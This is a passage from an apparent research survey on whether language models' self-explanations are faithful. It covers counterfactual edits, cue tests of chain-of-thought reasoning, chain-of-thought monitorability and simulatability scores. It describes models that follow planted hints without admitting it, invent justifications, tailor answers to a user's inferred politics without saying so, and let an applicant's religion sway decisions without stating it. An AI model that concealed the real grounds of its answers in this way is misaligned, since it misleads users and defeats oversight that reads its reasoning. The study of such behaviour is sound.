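| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Film reviews and pairs of sentences | Ten, 1B to 72B | Share of the text left unchanged, and similarity of meaning |

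The findings largely agree that capable models can usually write an edit that flips their answer in simple classification tasks, if the edit can be any size.

The findings on model size also conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but they tested no small models. In the 2026 results, most of the improvement comes lower in the size range. With the basic prompt, Qwen's flip rate on film reviews rose from 17% at 1.5B to 92% at 32B, and then only to 94% at 72B. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results with the basic prompt, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the larger Llama did better on all six datasets. This conflicts with their own statement that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often than larger ones.

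The measures of minimality capture largely different things. The invented edit that turned a man of 60 into a man of 30 with much lower readings has an excess distance of 0.38, which is very poor. But it changes only four characters, across three numbers in the written profile, so a measure based on the share of text changed would rate it as excellent. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* explicitly does not claim that its edits are the smallest possible. It finds that they stay close to the original, but they could still go much further than needed.

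The 2026 prompts also asked for minimal changes, and the largest models still flipped their answers more than 80% of the time, whereas the models on the feature-based tasks mostly failed when asked for the smallest edit. The most likely reason is that reviews are easier to flip. Changing "dull" to "engaging" makes a sentence clearly positive to almost any reader, so the model doesn't need to know where its own boundary lies. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a model that imitates people well both when it classifies and when it edits could pass the check without any model of itself. There is no similar common knowledge it can use to predict whether it would classify a 55-year-old with a cholesterol level of 225 as ill.

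Flip rates rise with model size, which is good evidence that larger models write more effective edits. It is weaker evidence that they can identify their own decision boundaries, and the results for o3 count against that claim. Models newer than o3 might do better on the feature-based tasks, but these experiments don't include any.

If an edit flips the model's answer, a user can make the edit more informative by removing the changes that the flip doesn't need. The user restores the original wording one change at a time, reruns the model after each, and keeps the restored wording if the answer stays flipped. For the Ned Kelly review, this would show whether swapping Australia with America had contributed anything. The final edit may not be the smallest one possible, but every change left in it is necessary to the flip.

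## Does a chain of thought show why the model gave its answer?

A chain of thought, unlike a post-hoc rationale, may be part of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought because their developers trained them to solve problems that way. Developers also read this text to check what a model is doing. But even if a chain of thought helps a model answer well, it may not show why the model gave that answer.

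### Planting a cue

The usual way to find out is to plant a cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, do it like this:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question. Asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, a model reasons its way to "Mississippian", which is correct.
2. They ask again with a cue that favours another option, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
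3. They keep the question only if the model switches to the option that the cue favours.
4. A judge model reads the reasoning behind each switched answer and decides whether it acknowledges the cue's influence.

In one response, the model reasoned that "Mississippian" seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice, which counts as an acknowledgement. In another, it did not mention the professor and instead justified its answer with the false claim that the Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders.

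In an invented example, a tester asks 200 questions, 40 answers change when the cue is added, and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 10 of those 40. The score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 160 questions don't count because the cue had no visible effect on them. Some answers also change by chance. Chua and Evans found that models changed 1% to 5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. If 4 of the 40 changes were due to chance, the reasoning correctly left out the cue in those cases, and the fairer score is 10/36, or 28%.

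The score doesn't show how often the cue changes the model's answer. A model that switched only 4 answers and acknowledged the cue once would also score 25%, but it would have failed to mention the cue's influence 3 times instead of 30. As models get better at resisting cues, the score is also based on fewer switched answers.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues used cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), on models of the GPT-3.5 generation. In one design, the worked examples in the prompt were biased towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds and never referred to the examples. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, then asked whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. They used a model with 175 billion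 weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced all of it with rows of dots.
- They had a language model reword it.

The model's answer to one problem depended on its written steps. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original reasoning correctly reached 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

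The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely reduced it. At least in the model tested, the benefit of reasoning therefore came from its content, not from the extra computing time or from information hidden in the phrasing.

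On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. However, the larger model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without any reasoning, which left few wrong answers for reasoning to correct. A later re-test, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examines the concern that what looks like unfaithfulness may instead reflect accuracy. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning can correctly describe how the model reached its answer even when it makes no difference to that answer.

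### Reasoning models and planted cues

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones, which they told to think step by step. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the cue in its reasoning.

| Cue | QwQ-32B (Qwen) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
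| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Reasoning models clearly did better, but the same Gemini model scored from 0% to 68% depending on the cue, so no single number describes how faithful its reasoning is. Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the advantage. DeepSeek-R1's developers mainly rewarded correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary models often reward whole responses that people like. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate responses in that way, it gave higher ratings to those that didn't mention the cue. Developers can also directly train models to mention cues.

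Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran cue tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives their result as less than 20%, well below the 47% to 68% that Chua and Evans found for a professor's opinion. The choice of cues may explain part of the gap, since cues in this research range from an expert's opinion to an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata.

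The choice of judge affects the score too. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored its results with two automatic judges, which put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. For cues that appeal to a model's tendency to please the user, the two scores differed by 43 percentage points. Chua and Evans use a strict standard, under which the reasoning must describe how the cue changed the answer, not merely repeat the cue, whereas a keyword search counts any reference to the cue.

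How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate section before the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to check 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, all from models with publicly available weights. About 88% of the reasoning sections referred to the hint, but only about 33% of the visible answers did.

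### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

Few real prompts contain a professor's opinion about the right option. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) therefore uses ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The correct answer is yes to exactly one question in each pair.

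One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs with the first wording and 126 of 200 with the reversed one. Each piece of reasoning looks acceptable alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

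The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

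These figures are not directly comparable with the results of cue tests, which look far worse, because the denominators differ. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the many that a model gets right, whereas a cue test divides only by the answers that the cue changed. A model could have a rate of 0.04% here and still usually fail to mention the professor when that cue changed its answer.

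Some of the contradictions might instead arise because different wording leads the model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Each chain of thought could then accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, because the changes in the facts systematically favour one answer and because they could partly detect the bias towards that answer in the model's activations before the reasoning began. They still describe the evidence as preliminary.

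*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for influences that reversed pairs can't reveal, such as the effect of an applicant's religion on a loan decision. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and suggests features that might matter. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of every input, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The target model decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether its decisions favour one of them. Where the two decisions differ, a judge reads the reasoning. The method flags a feature if it has a significant effect and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those cases. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant still counts as citing it.

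The researchers applied the method to seven models and to decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the one it rejected and as outweighed by good credit in the one it approved. The method also found effects nobody had specified in advance, such as a preference for formally written loan applications in two of Google's Gemma models.

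To test the method, the researchers told a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method caught 85% of these biases. The researchers warn that an edit may change more than the intended feature, and that some unmentioned factors may be legitimate.

The 30% threshold can flag a bias as hidden even when the reasoning cites it every time it matters. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model approves only the minority-religion version 100 times and only the other version 60 times, a net effect of 40 pairs, or 4 percentage points. If chance produces 60 flips in each direction, religion caused 40 of the 160 flips. Reasoning that cited religion in exactly those 40 would have a citation rate of 25%, which is below the threshold, so the method would still flag religion as a hidden bias. The shift in approvals is solid evidence of influence, but a low citation rate probably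 exaggerates how much the reasoning conceals.

### The case against treating it as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues generalise from results like these. According to *CoreThink* (2025), a paper that promotes its own reasoning method, they argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable interpretability. They see particular danger in fields such as law and healthcare, where a convincing rationale could mislead people who rely on it.

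According to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), a model's computation is distributed and runs in parallel, which may limit how well a written sequence of steps can represent it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the reasoning and a shortcut around it. In the heart disease example, the patient's age could affect the verdict through the shortcut while the written steps discuss only his ST segment.

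According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and for spotting undesired behaviour, a less absolute position than their paper's title suggests. They want additional checks that link the text to the model's internal computation.

### The reply from necessity

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad and asking whether it contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves some things out.

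The case that a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer is strongest for tasks the model can't do without writing. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing that token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them in later passes. The text must then contain those results in some form, even if it omits other things.

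Researchers can test whether a chain of thought shows why a model gave its answer by putting a cue to the answer in the prompt and making it hard to use. In an invented example, the prompt might say that the right option's number is the remainder when 391 is divided by 4. A model that needs to write out the calculation can't easily follow this cue without revealing it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of eleven models with an arithmetic cue and four other kinds, at several levels of difficulty. The models rarely followed a cue without mentioning it.

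However, this was also true of cues that the models could have decoded silently, so the need to write out their reasoning can't fully explain why they did so. The researchers conjecture that training made it an ingrained habit, and they didn't instruct the models to conceal anything. A habit offers much less assurance than a necessity, because different training or a different prompt could remove it.

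Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the text can leave out what the user most wants to know. Suppose a model can't judge whether a patient has heart disease without writing out a risk calculation. A mistake in the calculation would then change the answer. But the model might have chosen a low cut-off for "heart disease" because the user had said the patient looked ill, and the calculation wouldn't show that.

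Zaman and Srivastava studied omissions of this kind with a method called causal mediation analysis. It splits a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. Let p(input, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer:

Direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(without hint, hinted reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning)

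"Hinted reasoning" is reasoning that the model wrote when the hint was present but that doesn't mention the hint. To use invented numbers, suppose the model has a 10% chance of giving the hinted answer when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises that chance to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint and pasting in the hinted reasoning raises it from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points.

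Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect, through the reasoning, in all nine combinations of three small models and three datasets. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, even though it never mentioned the professor. But a persuasive false argument would produce the same result. A paragraph claiming that the Hohokam built temple mounds should make the answer "Hohokam" more likely whether or not it explains where that claim came from. A reader who wants to know why the model chose "Hohokam" therefore still gets the wrong reason.

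They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly to see whether it would eventually mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. For a hint in metadata or a black square, extra samples hardly raised that chance for these small models. The 90% figure overstates how often a user would see the hint mentioned, because a user normally sees one sample, and a 13% chance per sample would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real according to the researchers' own annotations, and taking 16 samples gives it more chances to report a false one.

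Other evidence suggests that a model may settle on an answer before it writes much. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on model activations. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted hint use as accurately as a language model that had read all of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on their answer.

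Barez and colleagues therefore have the better case on questions that a model can answer without much reasoning, including most questions in cue tests. On long calculations, the model probably does much of the work in the text. In both cases, a factor may have influenced the answer even if the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false, but "incomplete" understates the problem when an explanation leaves out the decisive influence.

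### Measurements on 2026 models

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Their cues were closer to what an AI assistant encounters in ordinary use. In one scenario, the model receives a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and evidence of whether the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's email. It is either a summary that states the user's political leaning or raw material from which the model has to infer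 it.

They also used a stricter standard than mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. From this they calculated how often a model tailored its answer silently:

silent tailoring = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

For instance, if half of the answers match and the decision appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, the rate of silent tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

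All 15 models were less likely to state their decision to tailor an answer to the user's preference when the evidence of that preference came from a tool, or when they had to infer the preference. Tailoring an answer without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's own message. Some of this may be coincidence, since a model might have given the same answer without the evidence. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without it.

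They then measured how much the chain of thought helped another model detect tailoring. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the conversation and the final answer, with and without the chain of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the chain of thought. That was at most 0.02 higher than without it, and for tool results the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gained slightly more, but no more than 0.03.

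Asking for disclosure did not solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent tailoring between evidence in tool results and evidence in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because silent tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message.

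## Do self-explanations help an observer predict the model?

A cue test can only detect influences that the tester thought to plant. A broader test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other questions. Simulatability is how well the observer can predict those answers after reading the explanation. In the example of the two heart patients, the explanation that named age would help the observer, but the one about blood supply would not.

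### Measuring the gain

The observer might have guessed correctly without any explanation, so what matters is the improvement. Mayne and colleagues have the observer make each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and calculate:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised simulatability gain (NSG) = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

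If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.33. This is a net figure, so the same gain could come from explanations that corrected 15 predictions in every 100 and turned 5 correct ones wrong. An NSG of 0 means the explanations made no difference to overall accuracy, and a negative score means the observer predicted more accurately without them.

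Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard tasks more comparable, but makes the score unstable when there is little room. If an observer gets 98 of 100 predictions right without explanations, getting one more right with them produces an NSG of 50%.

An observer's predictions can also improve simply because the explanation gives away the answer. This could happen in older tests, where the observer read the explanation of an answer and then predicted that same answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is that such runners are "likely to be exhausted", so the observer can pick the model's answer without reading the question.

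Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Even explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. To keep leaking explanations from dominating the score, they calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their examples by 30 points, while the other 10 have no effect. The ordinary gain is 27 points and the adjusted gain is 15, though all of the adjusted gain may still come from leakage.

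Asking the observer about a different input largely avoids the problem. Mayne and colleagues also show the observer the model's original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that only repeats that answer gives the observer no new information.

### Two discouraging early results

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 help people predict the models' answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

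"Do Models Explain Themselves?" (Chen et al., 2023) measured precision, which is the share of related questions on which the model gives the answer that a reader would infer from its explanation. On yes/no trivia questions, precision ranged from 77% to 84%, which the paper considered low. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanation. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4, so noisy ratings can't account for the result.

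The measure does detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But they did not test how well readers predicted the answers without an explanation, so precision alone can't show whether the explanations helped. A precision of 80% would be an improvement if readers could already get 75% right, but a decline if they could already get 85% right. Precision also leaves out every question to which the explanation implies no answer, which excluded more than 40% of the trivia questions generated for the test.

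*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made with and without explanations. It used yes/no questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring. It avoided questions with an objectively correct answer, because an explanation could help an observer predict those answers without revealing anything about the model. For example, an explanation that taught the observer calculus would help it predict a competent model's answers on a calculus test.

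GPT-4, the observer, read ten similar questions with the target model's probability of answering yes to each, and then predicted the probability for a new question. In one condition, it also read the target's explanation of each of the ten answers. The researchers scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, where 0 is a perfect score. For a target with 3 billion weights, the average error was 0.10 with or without self-explanations. For Vicuna 7B, it was 0.10 with them and 0.08 without. Three other kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and lists of important words, did not reliably help either.

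GPT-4 could use a good explanation to make better predictions. In a test with an artificial target whose decision rule was known, a vague but true description of the rule reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and exact details reduced it to 0.16. Ten human annotators who tried a sample of the original task also showed no clear overall benefit from explanations.

This result is strong evidence against the self-explanations of those two small models, but weaker evidence against self-explanations in general. The models were weak, and the observer saw ten answers even when it saw no explanations. It could already learn a good deal about the target from those answers, which left less for an explanation to add.

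### A more favourable result in 2026

Mayne and colleagues gave their observers only one earlier answer. Their procedure was as follows:

1. The target model reads a profile, answers a question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers pick a second profile from the same dataset, which for most datasets differs from the first in at most two features.
3. An observer model reads both profiles and the target's first answer, and predicts its second answer.
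4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with what the target actually answers.

The 7,000 pairs come in equal numbers from seven datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried Matton's method of changing one concept at a time, it produced a record of a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

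They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five observers. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows a selection.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
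|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

To achieve this, the observers probably had to predict the targets' mistakes, not just work out the correct answers. The targets were often wrong, and none of them classified more than 61% of the heart disease cases correctly.

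Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the targets did not always give the same answer to the same question. An observer that always predicted the target's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, as estimated by sampling each model repeatedly. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of these maximums.

### Misleading explanations

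Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the proprietary models in their breakdown. This definition does not require any observer to have been right before reading the explanation. Some of these cases may be hard to predict anyway, so the figures probably overstate how often an explanation caused the error.

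One of these cases is the traffic dilemma in which GPT-5.2 no longer followed its principle of not intervening after the researchers swapped the sexes of the potential victims. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models made the same reversal.

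Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. They made the observers' predictions worse for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models, with Gemma 3 12B scoring −30.4%. The researchers also tested two models on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, where the models scored only 9.4% and 2.9%.

The other datasets give little evidence that models are hiding prejudice. On the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the two profiles differed in race, sex or age, but they were more common when the profiles differed in education or occupation, which are relevant to income. On the breast cancer questions, a difference in radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Matton found explanations that hid social bias, but on a task designed to reveal it.

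Individual cases can still differ from the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000. It called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but did not mention race or marital status. When the profile described a black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours, the model predicted that she earned less. Because race and marital status both changed, this example can't show which of them affected the prediction.

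### How much comes from the model explaining itself

Without explanations, the observers expected too many changes. When the target's answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. The other four observers improved in the same way. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a real benefit. However, almost any argument for the original answer might make an observer less likely to predict a different one, even if the argument had nothing to do with how the target decided.

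To test whether a model's own explanation helps more than another model's, researchers gave observers an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a junior sales job would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet stressed that her pay was low for her age and education. In a second version of her profile, she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

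The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. The table gives the results for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the target | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
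| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations consistently helped more than explanations written by models from other families, and the differences are statistically significant. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the target's computation. The differences are even smaller when measured in accuracy. Accuracy had about 29 percentage points of room for improvement, so 1.7 points of NSG is roughly half a percentage point of accuracy, and 4.3 points is a little over one.

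Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, but that claim needs its own evidence. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers on tasks like these can do almost as well with another capable model's explanation as with the model's own.

The benefit also depends on the observer. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. On the sample of pairs it was tested on, Gemini predicted better without explanations than Qwen did with them. The implied NSG is 34% with Qwen as the observer and 23% with Gemini, so the same explanations look less faithful when the observer is stronger.

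### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Mayne and colleagues used only models as observers. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and the results are a reason for caution.

One study took trivia questions from the dataset that Chen and colleagues had used and created seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. The other four made more controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some", substituting a related word, adding a relevant fact or reversing an assumption. Participants read a question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), and then predicted its answer to a follow-up. In a second phase, they also read the robot's explanation.

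| Observer | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30 to 32 percentage points |
| Stronger model | 15 to 16 percentage points |
| People | 2 percentage points |

The people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. On the follow-up questions that models had freely written, accuracy barely changed, and on one of those sets it fell by 2 points. Accuracy improved most, by 6 points, on questions with an added fact. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, but the evidence for people is weak.

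The participants' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. One participant read that certain programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer when asked whether students are guaranteed lunch at school. An explanation helps in this way when the follow-up question depends on a criterion it stated. Another participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

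The gains for the observer models may also be partly artificial. Without explanations, the weaker observer was right on only 40.5% of the questions with an added fact, which is worse than chance on a yes/no task. It could decline to predict if it judged that the answer did not follow from what it had read, and the researchers report separately how often it made a prediction. The low score suggests that declining counted as a failure. If so, explanations could raise the score simply by making the model predict more often.

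Models may also be poor substitutes for human readers. Hong and Roth's observer model agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implied, which their annotators were trained to do. Ordinary users get no such training, so Mayne and colleagues' NSG is better evidence about automated monitoring than about what users learn.

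### Why the tests disagree

Findings on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully depend heavily on the test used. Siegel and colleagues found that they do. According to Mayne and colleagues, Matton found the opposite, and Parcalabescu and Frank found mixed results. In Mayne and colleagues' own tests, NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, from 11.0% to 35.6%, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.8%, Sonnet 33.8% and the larger Opus 28.4%.

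Even the Qwen trend depends on what the observer knows at the start. In a separate analysis, Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with both the first answer and its explanation with those made with neither. In this comparison, the smallest Qwen model showed the largest gain. It chose the same option almost every time, so an observer who saw one of its answers could learn a lot without reading the explanation.

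The results are more consistent on when a model should write its explanation. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it, and Hong and Roth found almost equal gains from the two. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation addressed to the user was more helpful than the chain of thought, which was more than five times as long. Even if reasoning text influences the answer, that does not make it a better guide to the model's other answers.

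A deeper cause of disagreement is that the tests use different definitions of a good explanation. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test sufficiency, or whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer, given the model's own beliefs about inputs. *NeuroFaith* compares an explanation with the model's internal representations. Simulatability requires only that the explanation improve the observer's predictions.

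An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without correctly describing how the model reached them. Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds numbers by the school method of carrying the 1, but Anthropic found that it adds in a different way. An observer who couldn't add could still learn the school method from this explanation and predict the model's answers to other sums, so the explanation would get a high NSG. A true explanation can also get a low score. If a model correctly says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age and flat ST segment, that may not help an observer predict its answer for a patient with different cholesterol.

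NSG therefore measures how much an explanation helps prediction, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Mayne and colleagues, however, describe an NSG of 100% as perfect faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues' doubts about linking similar answers to similar reasoning apply here too. If a small change to a profile leads the model to reason differently, a true explanation of its first answer could still lead the observer to the wrong prediction. Choosing profiles that differ in at most two features reduces this risk but can't remove it.

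### What an average leaves out

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% over all seven datasets but −30.4% on moral dilemmas, where its explanations made predictions worse. Someone who used the model for ethical questions and relied on the overall score would miss this.

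The average gain in accuracy also doesn't show which explanations are misleading. The model's stated confidence is a partial clue. Explanations that Claude Opus 4.5 labelled high-confidence improved observers' accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for those it labelled medium. This pattern held for all the proprietary models but not for all the smaller ones, and some high-confidence explanations were still misleading.

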